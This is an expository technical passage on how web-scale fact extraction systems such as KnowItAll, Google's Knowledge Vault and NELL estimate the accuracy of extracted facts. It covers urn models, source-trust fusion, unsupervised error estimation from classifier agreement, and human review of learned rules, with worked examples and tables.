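$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid f_1,\dots,f_5)}{P(\text{false}\mid f_1,\dots,f_5)}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\prod_{i=1}^{5}\frac{P(f_i\mid\text{true})}{P(f_i\mid\text{false})}$$

If 80% of real cities and 10% of other phrases pass each test, every pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is a city by 8. Starting from even odds, a candidate that passes all five tests has a probability of 0.99997. If the five tests all measure the same thing, however, the five passes should count as one, and the probability should be 0.89. Etzioni and colleagues acknowledged that naive Bayes pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1, and used it mainly to rank candidates.

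KnowItAll itself chose the examples it needed to set the thresholds. It gathered at least 200 candidates per class, took the 20 with the highest average PMI as positive examples, and used other classes' positives as negatives. People supplied two names for each class, such as "country" and "nation", because a single name can be ambiguous ("country" is also a musical genre). They also discarded a few bad examples by hand, including NATO and Iroquois for countries.

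KnowItAll extracted 54,753 facts in four days. The table shows how much the check helped at one threshold for each class. The last column gives the share of correct extractions that passed the check.

| Class | Precision without the check | Precision with it | Correct extractions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Cities | 71% | 98% | 76% |
| Actors | 69% | 96% | 85% |
| Films | 49% | 78% | 57% |
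| Countries | 35% | 79% | 87% |

Nearly all the false countries that scored above 0.8 were groups of countries, such as NAFTA and North America. But KnowItAll rejected correct candidates more often than it accepted wrong ones. Rare names often fell just below several thresholds, and an ambiguous name could fail because most pages use it in another sense. For example, few pages that contain the word "normal" are about the city of Normal, Illinois.

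KnowItAll also stopped searching for a class when its latest 100 extractions contained more than 20 low-probability candidates for every high-probability one. In the search for countries, it found 194 correct names and 357 wrong ones with this rule, and 387 correct and 2,777 wrong without it. The additional errors made the check less useful, so at a precision of about 87%, KnowItAll kept 148 correct countries with the rule and 130 without it.

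Etzioni, Cafarella and colleagues (2005) added learned patterns, subclasses and web lists to KnowItAll in *Unsupervised Named-Entity Extraction from the Web*. At 90% precision, these produced four to eight times as many facts, and KnowItAll found more than 10,000 cities missing from the reference gazetteer. The learned patterns brought back part of the bootstrapping loop, since KnowItAll derived them from its own extractions.

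### Why a count depends on the amount of text

Hit counts required many search queries. A cheaper method is to count how often the extractor itself found a candidate. The usual formula for this was noisy-or:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the extractor found the candidate, and $p$ is the probability that a single extraction is right. NELL's formula is noisy-or with $p=0.5$ and with $k$ counting patterns instead of extractions. The total number of extractions, $n$, doesn't appear in it.

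Downey, Etzioni and Soderland (2005), in *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction*, included $n$ by treating extraction as drawing balls from an urn. Each ball has a label, such as "Paris", and many balls can share one. The labels form two sets, correct ones ($C$) and errors ($E$). The extractor draws a ball, reads it and puts it back. If $f_x$ is the share of balls with label $x$, the probability that a label seen $k$ times in $n$ draws is correct is

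$$P(\text{correct}\mid k,n)=\frac{\sum_{x\in C}f_x^{\,k}(1-f_x)^{n-k}}{\sum_{x\in C\cup E}f_x^{\,k}(1-f_x)^{n-k}}$$

The numerator adds up each correct label's probability of appearing exactly $k$ times, and the denominator does the same for all labels.

Suppose an urn has 2,000 correct cities and 2,000 errors, and 90% of its balls carry correct labels. If all cities are equally common and all errors are equally common, each city has a share of 0.00045 and each error 0.00005. The table follows a label that appears four times as the number of draws grows tenfold:

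| Draws | Expected appearances of a city | Expected appearances of an error | Noisy-or, $p=0.9$ | Urns model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| 20,000 | 9 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.69 |
| 50,000 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 0.9999 | 0.00001 |

Four appearances in 5,000 draws are more than most cities get and far more than most errors get. In 50,000 draws, an error would be expected to appear about four times, and almost every city would appear more often.

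Noisy-or gets worse as the extractor processes more text, because more errors repeat and it gives any label that appears at least twice a confidence of at least 0.99. In this example, about 53 of the 2,000 errors appear at least twice in 5,000 draws, and about 1,425 do in 50,000 draws.

The last row is extreme because it assumes that all cities are equally common, which real cities aren't. If 200 of the 2,000 cities were as rare as the errors, a label with four appearances after 50,000 draws would almost certainly be one of 200 rare cities or 2,000 errors, so the probability that it was a city would be about 9%. Downey and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that label frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few labels are very common and most are rare. They estimated the shape of the distribution from the extraction counts, without labelled examples.

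Downey and colleagues reported that the urns model's log-likelihoods were, on average, 15 times better than those of noisy-or and PMI. Log-likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the label in the table is wrong, a confidence of 0.9999 lowers the score by 9.2 points, and a confidence of 0.69 lowers it by 1.2. A large gain on this measure need not mean a better ranking, because with one extractor and a fixed amount of text, the urns model and noisy-or both put labels with higher counts first, as long as correct labels are usually the more common ones. But a program that promotes everything above 0.9 would accept very different lists depending on which of the two it used. They also found that the urns model did about as well as two standard classifiers when labelled training examples were available.

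### One urn for each pattern

To combine several patterns, Downey and colleagues gave each its own urn. The formula then multiplies each label's chances across the urns before adding them up:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid k_1,\dots,k_m)=\frac{\sum_{x\in C}\prod_i f_{ix}^{\,k_i}(1-f_{ix})^{n_i-k_i}}{\sum_{x\in C\cup E}\prod_i f_{ix}^{\,k_i}(1-f_{ix})^{n_i-k_i}}$$

The share $f_{ix}$ can differ between urns, which makes it possible to represent errors that only one pattern produces.

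Suppose a label appears four times in 20,000 draws from each of two urns like the one above. If errors are equally common in both urns, the second urn raises the probability that the label is correct only from 0.69 to 0.83. If the first pattern's errors are ten times rarer in the second urn, the probability rises above 0.9999. Noisy-or would count eight extractions in both cases. The strength of the evidence depends on how far the two patterns share errors, which someone has to assume or estimate.

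### Google's Knowledge Vault

*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) described a much larger attempt to combine extractions with existing knowledge. Google's extractors processed ordinary text, the structure of web pages, tables, and annotations that site owners had added for search engines. They produced facts as triples, such as (Tom Cruise, birth date, 7/3/1962).

The extractors took their list of subjects and predicates from Freebase, a database of facts that people had checked. Most of the extractors for text and page structure also learned from Freebase, by distant supervision. This method treats passages that mention both the subject and object of a known fact, such as a film and its director, as examples of how people express that relation. Some of these passages don't express the relation, so the training data contain mistakes. But the facts used to find the passages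 come from Freebase, not from earlier extractions.

Knowledge Vault also used the graph of known facts to estimate how plausible a new fact was before looking at the text. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, which discusses the project, describes two ways to do this. One finds patterns in the existing links, such as that two people with the same child are more likely to be married. The other learns a set of numbers for each entity and uses them to predict missing links.

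In a simple Bayesian example, suppose weak evidence from a web page multiplies by 10 the odds that two people are married. A prior probability of 1% then rises to about 9%. If the two have a child in common and the prior is therefore 50%, it rises to about 91%. Basing the prior on related facts in this way helps with facts that few pages mention, but it also favours typical facts over unusual ones and can lend support to false claims that fit the pattern.

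Knowledge Vault rated 271 million of its 1.6 billion triples at least 90% likely to be true, according to Dejan Marketing's *What is Google Knowledge Vault?*, a blog post about the paper. Dong (2014) said in a talk that the existing Knowledge Graph, which supplied facts to Google's search engine, required 99% accuracy.

### Labels from an incomplete database

To check such probabilities, Google needed to know which triples were true, and nobody could judge 1.6 billion by hand. The 2014 conference paper *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) used a rule called the local closed-world assumption. It labels a triple true if Freebase contains it, and false if Freebase has a different value for the same subject and predicate. If Freebase has no value, the triple gets no label. For example, a birth date for Tom Cruise that differs from the one in Freebase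 counts as false, but a birth date for someone who has none in Freebase is left out of the test.

Comparing extracted triples with Freebase labelled 650 million of them, about 30% as true. For individual extractors, the share labelled true ranged from 9% to 78%. If Freebase has any values for a subject and predicate, the rule rejects values it doesn't list. This works well for birth dates, but wrongly rejects a film's real cast members if Freebase lists only some of them. The rule also can't label triples whose subject and predicate Freebase doesn't cover, and the extractors may be less accurate on those.

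### Weighing sources by their record

Dong and colleagues then compared ways of estimating each triple's probability from the sources that supported it, treating every combination of an extractor and a web page as a separate source. The simplest method was voting. If seven of ten sources gave the same value, that value got a probability of 0.7. When only one source gave a value, that value got a probability of 1, although only 56% of triples with that predicted probability were true.

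A better method, ACCU, estimates an accuracy $A$ for each source. It assumes one true value and $N$ equally likely false ones. Each source that supports a value then multiplies that value's odds by

$$\frac{N A}{1-A}$$

Every source starts with the same accuracy, normally 0.8. The program calculates the probability of each value, resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its values, and repeats both steps. POPACCU, which the researchers developed further, works the same way but uses the observed frequencies of false values instead of assuming they are equally common.

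This loop can entrench its own assumptions. If a source supplies only one triple, and no other source gives a value for the same item, the source's assumed accuracy of 0.8 becomes the triple's probability, which then confirms the assumed accuracy. Half of the sources supplied just one triple. Leaving out sources whose accuracy the program couldn't assess made the probabilities more reliable, but left 8.2% of triples without a probability.

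The researchers also grouped pages by website and predicate, dropped sources with low accuracy, and set the starting accuracies from Freebase. With all these changes, 94% of triples rated above 0.9 were true, as were 60% of those rated between 0.4 and 0.6 and 20% of those rated below 0.1. The ratings were fairly well calibrated, but too low at the bottom of the scale, where 70% of the triples were.

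The researchers examined 20 triples that the program had rated certain but the Freebase rule had labelled false. Ten were correct or reasonable values that Freebase lacked or gave at a different level of detail, such as "New York City" instead of "USA". Eight were genuine errors, one was a mistake in Freebase, and the researchers couldn't judge the last. If half of all the triples rated above 0.9 but labelled false were likewise correct or reasonable, the true precision above that rating would be about 97%, not 94%.

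They also checked 20 triples that the program had rated impossible but Freebase listed as true. Thirteen were about attributes with several correct values, such as a person's children, and the program had accepted only one. The other seven involved places or similar values at different levels of detail. For example, the program rejected "San Francisco" because it had accepted "California".

### Separating the page from the extractor

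The method above can't distinguish errors on the page from errors made by the extractor. Dong and colleagues checked 25 false triples by hand and found only one that was stated on the page. In most cases, an extractor had attached a fact to the wrong entity or misread the page. Attributing these errors to the page would make a reliable website look unreliable.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, added a step that estimates what each page states before judging whether it is true. For an extractor, let $R$ be the probability that it extracts a value the page states, and $Q$ the probability that it extracts one the page doesn't. Extracting a value multiplies the odds that the page states it by $R/Q$, and failing to extract it multiplies them by $(1-R)/(1-Q)$.

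Their example uses five extractors and eight web pages to determine Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages say the USA, two say Kenya, and two don't mention it. The extractors make so many mistakes that the USA and Kenya each get 12 extractions, so counting them gives a tie.

One page does not give his nationality, but two extractors extract "Kenya" from it. One of them is fairly reliable, with $R=0.99$ and $Q=0.06$, so its extraction multiplies the odds that the page states "Kenya" by 16.5. The other is equally likely to extract a value whether or not it is there, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The best extractor, with $R=0.99$ and $Q=0.01$, finds no nationality on the page, which divides the odds by 99. After including the remaining two extractors, the probability that the page states "Kenya" is 7%.

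The same calculation correctly recovers what is written on the other pages, which leaves four pages for the USA and two for Kenya. If each page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible false answers, each page multiplies its answer's odds by 15, and the probability of "USA" is 99.5%.

The researchers applied this method to 2.8 billion triples from 16 extractors. The table gives the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better:

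| Method | Default starting accuracies | Starting accuracies from Freebase |
|---|---|---|
| Page and extractor combined | 0.131 | 0.063 |
| Page and extractor separate | 0.105 | 0.054 |

Using Freebase made more difference than separating the two kinds of error. But the test labels came partly from Freebase, so this comparison favours the methods that started from it. The methods also covered different sets of triples. With Freebase, the version that separated the errors assigned probabilities to 86% of triples, compared with 95% for the version that combined them.

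Estimating what pages say also let the researchers score how trustworthy the pages were. They scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, using those with at least five triples that the model judged correctly extracted. They checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, which ranks pages by the links to them. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

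### Why a fixed base limits drift

Google's systems were probably less prone to drift than NELL because their extractors learned mainly from facts that people had checked. If an extractor wrongly classified computer files as baked goods, that triple might get a high probability, but the extractor wouldn't use it as an example for finding more baked goods. The accuracy estimates still influenced each other, but Freebase could supply their starting values, and the estimation normally stopped after five rounds.

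This is inferred from the design, not measured. Each of the two fusion studies used a single collection of triples, one from October 2013 and the other from July 2014, so neither shows what would happen over years of retraining. Dong and colleagues did suggest using triples with very low probabilities as negative training examples. That would have reintroduced some feedback, and true facts that the system had wrongly rejected could then have taught the extractors to miss other true facts.

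The fixed base also limited what the extractors could learn. They found new facts about subjects already in Freebase, and 83% of the triples they extracted were not in Freebase, but the system didn't add new entities or predicates. NELL could find names that nobody had listed, which is both useful and risky.

### Copies, shared faults and rare facts

Copying can make one mistake look like independent agreement. Suppose three pages give a person's correct birth year, while a fourth gives a wrong year that nine other websites copy. If a program assumes that each page has an accuracy of 0.6 and that there are ten possible false values, treating the pages as independent gives odds of about 170 million to one in favour of the wrong year. Counting the wrong page and its copies as one page gives odds of 225 to one in favour of the right year. The error can then grow, because the program lowers its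 accuracy estimates for the pages that disagree with the copies.

Programs can detect copying by looking for pages that share unusual mistakes. But comparing every pair among billions of pages is impractical, and *Knowledge-Based Trust* leaves the problem unsolved. Shared mistakes can also come from the extractor rather than the pages, so a program could wrongly flag two independent websites as copying each other.

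An extractor that misreads a common page design can repeat one error thousands of times. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* reports eight genuine errors among 20 triples rated certain, all of which came from one or two extractors making the same mistake on many pages. Triples with 100 supporting sources were only 60% accurate, and those with 1,000 were 75% accurate. Agreement between different extractors was better evidence. Among triples with the same number of sources, those found by at least eight extractors were on average 70% more accurate, in relative terms, than those found by one. But accuracy fell sharply between eight and nine extractors because some extractors shared methods.

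Separating pages from extractors helps when a good extractor disagrees with a bad one, as in the Obama example, but not when all of them use the same faulty software to match names to entities. If that software confuses the musical *Les Misérables* with the novel, every extractor will attach the musical's facts to the novel, and the program will then treat the pages as wrong.

Rare facts that are correct may have no more support than errors. In the October 2013 collection, 75% of triples came from a single extractor and 51% from a single page. Nearly 30% of each group was correct, so discarding either group would have removed many true facts. Pooling pages from the same website gives the program more evidence about the site's reliability, but a website that is usually right can still be wrong about an obscure person. The graph-based prior helps only if the database already has relevant facts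 about that person.

### Repeated answers from language models

More recent work uses language models to combine knowledge from different sources. *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025), a survey, describes the central task as entity alignment, or deciding whether entries in two datasets refer to the same thing. It reports that older methods still struggle with differences in meaning, very large collections and changing facts, which newer systems based on language models increasingly target. Better alignment could prevent mistakes like the one with *Les Misérables*. At Google, linking a fact to the wrong entity contributed to 44% of the false triples in the sample of 25.

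A program can also easily ask a language model the same question many times, but all the answers come from the same source. Suppose a model gives the same wrong birth year in 70% of its answers. Asking it 100 times will almost always produce a majority for that year, and combining the answers with noisy-or would make that year look nearly certain. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but they add no evidence about when the person was born. A second model adds evidence only if it doesn't share the first one's error, which is hard to ensure when both have learned from the same web pages.

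## Estimating accuracy without labelled data

Google could check its probabilities against Freebase. NELL had no comparable store of verified facts, but several of its components classified the same noun phrases. Between 2014 and 2017, Emmanouil Platanios, Tom Mitchell and others published three methods that used how often the components agreed to estimate how often each one was wrong.

### Three classifiers, three unknowns

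When two classifiers make independent errors, their disagreement rate limits both error rates but determines neither, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. A third classifier adds two equations and one unknown, for a total of three equations and three unknowns.

The algebra is easier if agreement runs from 0 to 1 in a different way. If classifiers $i$ and $j$ have error rates $e_i$ and $e_j$ and agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of items, let

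$$c_{ij}=2a_{ij}-1=(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$$

Classifiers that always agree have $c_{ij}=1$, and classifiers that agree half the time, as two coins would, have $c_{ij}=0$. The second equality holds only if the errors are independent. Multiplying $c_{12}$ by $c_{13}$ and dividing by $c_{23}$ cancels the other two classifiers and leaves $(1-2e_1)^2$, so

$$1-2e_1=\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

For example, three classifiers for the category City might use context, lists and spelling respectively, with error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The context and list classifiers agree on 0.74 of phrases, context and spelling on 0.66, and lists and spelling on 0.62. The values of $c$ are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives $\sqrt{0.48\times0.32/0.24}=0.8$, so $e_1=0.1$. This is the context classifier's true error rate, calculated without any labelled phrases.

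Taking the positive square root assumes that the classifier is right more than half the time. Agreement rates can't confirm this, because they would be the same if every classifier reversed all its answers.

The formula fails if the classifiers share mistakes. Let all three fail together on a tenth of the phrases, as two of NELL's components did on "persistent cookies", and behave as before on the rest. The agreement rates rise to 0.766, 0.694 and 0.658, with these results:

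| Classifier | True error before | Estimate before | True error with shared failures | Estimate with shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 10% | 10% | 19% | 9.6% |
| Lists | 20% | 20% | 28% | 17.1% |
| Spelling | 30% | 30% | 37% | 26.0% |

All three classifiers have become worse, but their estimated error rates have fallen. When all three misclassify a phrase, they agree on it, and the formula gives lower error estimates when the classifiers agree more often.

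### A preference for independence

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, presented the three-classifier solution and then dropped its main assumption. They treated the rate at which each group of classifiers errs together as a further unknown. The agreement rate of each group gives one equation, but the unknowns always outnumber the equations. Four classifiers give 11 equations and 15 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of error rates fit the observed agreement. The method picks the set that comes closest to independence by minimising

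$$\sum_{|A|\ge2}\Bigl(e_A-\prod_{i\in A}e_i\Bigr)^2$$

Here $A$ is any group of two or more classifiers, and $e_A$ is the share of items on which they are all wrong. The solution must match the observed agreement and keep every individual error rate below one half, and $e_A$ cannot be higher for a group than for any smaller group within it.

They tested the method on 15 NELL categories, including animal, beverage, person and river. Each had roughly 19,000 to 22,000 noun phrases with known labels, which the researchers used only to measure the true error rates. Four classifiers judged the phrases, based on the adjectives, the verbs, or the words and phrases that occurred with them, or on their spelling. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points:

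| Method | All phrases | 50 phrases per category |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula, three classifiers, independence assumed | 2.82 | not reported |
| Closest to independence | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.77 | 20.06 |
| Maximum likelihood with a preference for independence | 1.54 | 13.11 |

The maximum likelihood methods look for the error rates that make the observed answers most probable. The researchers suspected that their solver got stuck on poor solutions. The method that stays closest to independence also ranked the four classifiers correctly in every category. This test is the basis for Mitchell and colleagues' statement that the estimates differ from the true accuracies by less than 0.01 on average.

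The first two rows of the table don't isolate the effect of relaxing independence, because the exact formula used three classifiers and the other method used four. With three, the two methods give the same answer whenever the exact formula produces valid error rates, because an independent solution fits the agreement rates perfectly and the quantity to minimise is already zero. The improvement must therefore come from adding the spelling classifier, or from cases where the formula gave invalid error rates.

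The formula did break down in some categories, giving error rates below zero or above one half. For example, suppose that on 100 phrases one classifier makes 10 mistakes, a second makes 10 different ones, and a third makes all 20. The third is the worst, but because it always agrees with the majority, the formula estimates its error rate at −1.6%. A component that trains on beliefs the others produced could likewise repeat their mistakes and have its error rate underestimated.

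A fourth classifier doesn't necessarily expose shared failures either. If four classifiers all misclassify the same 10% of items and each independently misclassifies 20% of the rest, each has a true error rate of 28%. The solution closest to independence gives an estimated error rate of about 17.5%.

### How dependent NELL's errors were

Platanios and colleagues also used the labels to measure how far the four classifiers were from independence. For each pair, they divided the rate of joint errors by the rate expected under independence and measured how far that ratio was from 1. The average distance was 8.18, where independent errors would give 0, so on average pairs erred together roughly nine times as often as they would have by chance. Mitchell and colleagues later wrote that NELL "comes close" to meeting the conditions for the exact formula, which is hard to reconcile with this figure.

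However, the figure does not necessarily mean that the components learned errors from one another. Suppose a category contains 5% of the phrases, and each classifier misses half the members and wrongly accepts 1% of the non-members, with errors independent within each group. Each classifier then has an error rate of 3.45%, and two of them err together on 1.26% of phrases, over ten times the 0.12% that independence predicts. They share errors only because members are harder to classify than non-members. The exact formula would still underestimate each error rate, giving 2.2%.

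The method did worse in a second test, outside NELL, where classifiers used brain scans to tell which of two passages from a novel someone had been reading. Each classifier relied on a different feature of the text, such as word length or the characters' emotions. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 points with all eight. The scan data had only 924 labelled examples for each of 11 brain regions.

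Adding classifiers helps, but each one doubles the number of groups and makes the calculation much larger. Eight classifiers have 255 unknown error rates, and eleven have 2,047. Using only pairwise agreement made the program three times faster on the NELL data and eight times faster on the scans, with little change in the results.

### Estimating the answers along with the errors

The 2014 method estimates error rates but not which answers are right, and it requires every classifier to label every phrase. A second paper with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell, 2016), addressed both limits with a Bayesian model. The model treats the true label of each phrase as unknown. Each classifier $j$ has an error rate $e_j$, and outputs the true label with probability $1-e_j$ and the opposite label otherwise.

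The program starts with guesses and then repeats two steps 6,000 times. It draws a label for each phrase based on the current error rates, then draws new error rates based on how often each classifier differs from those labels. It discards the first 4,000 rounds and averages every tenth one after that.

For example, let the current error rates be 0.1 for context, 0.2 for lists and 0.3 for spelling, with even odds before any evidence. If only the context classifier accepts "Lisbon" as a city, the odds that it is one are

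$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}=0.96$$

The best classifier almost exactly balances the other two, whereas a majority vote would reject Lisbon.

The model's prior has a mean error rate of about 9% and puts the probability that a classifier is wrong more than half the time at only one in 1,000. This rules out the solution in which every answer is reversed. But if most of NELL's components were wrong about a category, the same assumption would bias the estimate towards the wrong answer.

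Two extensions share information when data are scarce. One groups categories in which the classifiers have similar error rates, and the other also groups the classifiers. On the two tasks used in 2014, the three versions did about equally well with all the data, but the version with both groupings did best with a tenth of it. Platanios and colleagues reported that their models beat every competing method with all the data, but gave the results only as bar charts.

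The paper warns about dependence by noting that when eight of ten people agree on a political question, their agreement means less if all eight belong to one party. Yet all three models assume that, once the true label and the error rates are fixed, each classifier errs independently of the others. Grouping classifiers with similar error rates doesn't account for shared mistakes, because two classifiers can each be wrong 10% of the time on entirely different phrases. The simple model would count two identical copies of a classifier as two independent pieces of evidence.

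### Broken constraints as evidence of error

If one component calls "salmon" a fish and another calls it a city, at least one is wrong, even if each agrees with the other components for its own category. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) used mutual exclusion and subset links between categories to add this kind of evidence. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Ontology Structures and Unlabeled Data for Learning* (Balcan, Blum and Mansour), analysed theoretically how declared links between categories help a learner whose data is mostly unlabelled.

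The 2017 method expresses everything as logical rules. Some link a classifier's answer to the truth, for instance that if it accepts a phrase and is not making an error, the phrase belongs to the category. Its rule for mutual exclusion is

$$\text{ME}(d_1,d_2)\wedge\hat f^{\,d_1}_j(x)\wedge f^{\,d_2}(x)\rightarrow e^{d_1}_j$$

If categories $d_1$ and $d_2$ are mutually exclusive, and classifier $j$ puts $x$ in $d_1$ when $x$ belongs to $d_2$, then classifier $j$ is wrong.

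Every quantity can take any value from 0 to 1, and a rule can be partly broken. Say a classifier gives "Phoenix" a score of 0.9 as a bird, while the program currently rates its membership of City at 0.8. For this rule, the degree of violation is

$$\max(0,\;1+0.9+0.8-e-2)=\max(0,\;0.7-e)$$

An error rate of 0.1 leaves a violation of 0.6. The program can reduce it by raising the classifier's error rate or by lowering its confidence that Phoenix is a city. It looks for the values that minimize the weighted total of such penalties across all the phrases. Phoenix is both a city and a mythical bird, so under this rule a correct answer would count as evidence of error.

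Exclusion rules also help with the problem of reversed answers. Most phrases don't name a bird, a city or a river, so if every classifier's answers were reversed, the classifiers would put those phrases in all the categories at once and break nearly every exclusion rule.

The researchers tested the method on 553,940 noun phrases with six of NELL's own classifiers, not all of which judged every phrase. One test had seven mutually exclusive categories, and another had 11 with both exclusion and subset links. They also repeated the 15-category test, which used no constraints. The paper adds up the deviations of all the classifiers, so the table divides its figures by the number of classifiers to give an average in percentage points:

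| Method | 15 categories, four classifiers | Seven categories, six classifiers | 11 categories, six classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.12 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Closest to independence (2014) | 0.65 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Simple Bayesian model (2016) | 0.15 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Bayesian model with both groupings (2016) | 0.63 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Logical rules (2017) | 0.09 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Majority vote treats the most common answer as the truth and counts how often each classifier differs from it. It did better than the 2014 method in all three tests. On the 15 categories it also did slightly better than the simple Bayesian model, although the 2016 paper had reported that the Bayesian model was more accurate. That paper measured squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

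The rules gave the best estimates in all three tests and ran in about ten minutes on a laptop, compared with about 100 minutes for the Bayesian model with both groupings. They also gave the best combined answers in the two tests with constraints, where their areas under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) were 0.508 and 0.615, compared with 0.372 and 0.447 for majority vote.

### An easy test and a harder one

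On the 15 categories, majority vote scored 0.999 on the same scale. When the majority is almost always right, comparing a classifier with it is nearly the same as comparing the classifier with the truth, so almost any sensible method will estimate the error rate well. The "less than 0.01" result therefore comes from an easy test. In the other two tests, the majority was often wrong, and every method's estimates were much further off.

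NIPS accepted the 2017 paper and published its reviews, in which one referee asked why the scores differed so much and which test best represented NELL's real task. The published reviews don't include a direct answer. The harder tests are probably closer to that task, since they used more of NELL's own classifiers and many more phrases. Another referee wrote that the paper explained how the method worked but not why it gave such good results without constraints.

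The first referee also suggested estimating false positives and false negatives separately, which matters a great deal for drift. Suppose 100 of 10,000 phrases are rivers. A classifier that accepts 50 rivers and 50 other phrases makes 100 errors, counting the 50 rivers it missed, for an error rate of 1%. One that accepts only ten phrases, all of them rivers, makes 90 errors, for a rate of 0.9%. An estimate accurate to half a percentage point is too coarse to separate these rates, yet half of what the first classifier adds to the list is wrong and everything the second adds is correct.

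The tests also used fixed sets of phrases rather than the newest batch from each round, so they don't show whether the estimates would have risen as a category drifted. The constraints could help only if the category drifted towards one that NELL already had.

### Consistent and wrong

Mitchell and colleagues also raise a more basic problem for these methods, which is that a learner can observe its consistency but not its correctness. They list as an open question the conditions under which a learner that becomes more consistent must also become more correct, and they describe the 2014 method as one step towards an answer.

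The question matters more once a learner starts to use these estimates, because its components can come to agree more often by becoming more accurate or by copying each other, and the estimates don't distinguish between the two. For example, if the learner retrains the spelling classifier for City until it exactly copies the list classifier, including its 20% error rate, those two always agree, and each agrees with the context classifier on 74% of phrases. The formula then gives the list and spelling classifiers an error rate of zero, and the context classifier, whose actual error rate is 10%, an error rate of 26%. A learner that relied on these estimates would discount its most accurate classifier and train on the other two.

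By 2018 the NELL team had tested the three methods on the system's outputs but had not built any of them into its learning loop. NELL still had little ability to monitor itself. For example, it kept searching for new countries after a year of finding no useful ones. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that accuracy estimates would let NELL focus on the categories that most needed improvement.

A modest number of labels would be enough to reveal the shared failures in the earlier example. By labelling 400 randomly chosen phrases, a person could measure the context classifier's true error rate of 19% to within about four points, which is enough to reject the estimate of 9.6%. The same labels could be used to check every classifier in a category, and the 2017 method can use labels where they exist. But NELL had 754 categories and relations by then, so checking each of them once with 400 labels would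 take about 300,000 judgements.

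## Human checking and what it caught

People supplied 85,088 judgements in NELL's first 802 rounds, which lasted until about November 2014. Checking every predicate once would have taken about 300,000. According to Mitchell and colleagues, nearly all of the judgements marked a belief as wrong. People gave them where they noticed errors, so the total doesn't show how accurate NELL was.

### Approving rules in the first 67 days

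Carlson and colleagues planned to have a person spend 10 to 15 minutes a day keeping NELL on track. In the first published run, which lasted 67 days, people did much less. They judged only the inference rules that NELL had learned from its own beliefs, spending a few minutes on them after every tenth round. NELL learned an average of 66.5 new rules each time, and people approved 92% of them.

One rule that they rejected concluded that any media company that is a blog is a newspaper in New York. NELL had given it a probability of 0.62. In their October 2010 talk, Mitchell and colleagues listed three other rejected rules, with the number of known cases for and against each:

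| Rejected rule | Probability | Cases for | Cases against | Cases with no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team that plays basketball plays in the NBA | 0.94 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| A city is its state's capital if the state "plays in the NBA" | 0.80 | 16 | 2 | 23 |
| A university plays basketball | 0.61 | 246 | 124 | 3,063 |

The first rule is the basketball equivalent of NELL's rule about football teams and the NFL, and probably had no counterexamples for the same reason. Its probability was above the 0.9 threshold, so without the human check NELL could have promoted the rule's conclusions immediately. The second rule makes sense only because a name like "Utah" can mean either a state or its basketball team. NELL's data strongly supported both rules, but a person can spot the mistakes in seconds.

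By the 120th round, people had approved 486 of 565 rules, or 86%. If this count includes the rules from the first run, they approved only about 70% of the later ones. NELL learned its rules from its beliefs, so a growing number of false beliefs may have produced worse rules.

### Why one rule or pattern is worth many facts

The 486 approved rules produced 3,948 new beliefs, or about eight each. In the first run, though, only 12% of approved rules produced any candidate that no other rule had, and those rules averaged 69.5 new candidates each. Rejecting a bad rule can have a larger effect by preventing errors. The rule about universities applied to 3,063 unlabeled cases, and NELL would have promoted any of its conclusions that a second component supported.

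Judging a text pattern has a similar advantage. Carlson and colleagues expected a pattern like "X are enabled in", from the cookies error, to occur with only a few of the baked goods NELL knew. That could mean the pattern is bad, or that it leads to a kind of baked good NELL hasn't yet found. NELL can't easily distinguish these cases, but a person can. If the pattern extracts 40 false baked goods, rejecting it deals with all 40, while rejecting "persistent cookies" leaves 39 to check.

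They therefore proposed active learning, in which the program chooses the questions a person answers. They also cited earlier research showing that labelling can take much less time when people judge features, such as patterns, instead of individual examples. But nobody judged patterns during the first run, and Mitchell's team later corrected the cookies error by hand.

### Five minutes per predicate

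From the 100th round, people reviewed NELL's beliefs every ten rounds, spending about five minutes on each predicate. At the first review, 137 of the 182 predicates needed little or no correction, and their estimated precision was at least 90%. The other 45 needed major corrections. For these, the reviewers labelled some negative examples and deleted everything NELL had extracted after a chosen round.

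Deleting by round is fast but imprecise. By the 100th round, NELL had 2,636 entries for emotions, and the most recent included "policy relevance" and "change", but also "fierce joy" and "mild bitterness". A cut-off early enough to remove the first two would probably remove the others too. It would also leave NELL with any bad patterns it had learned before that round.

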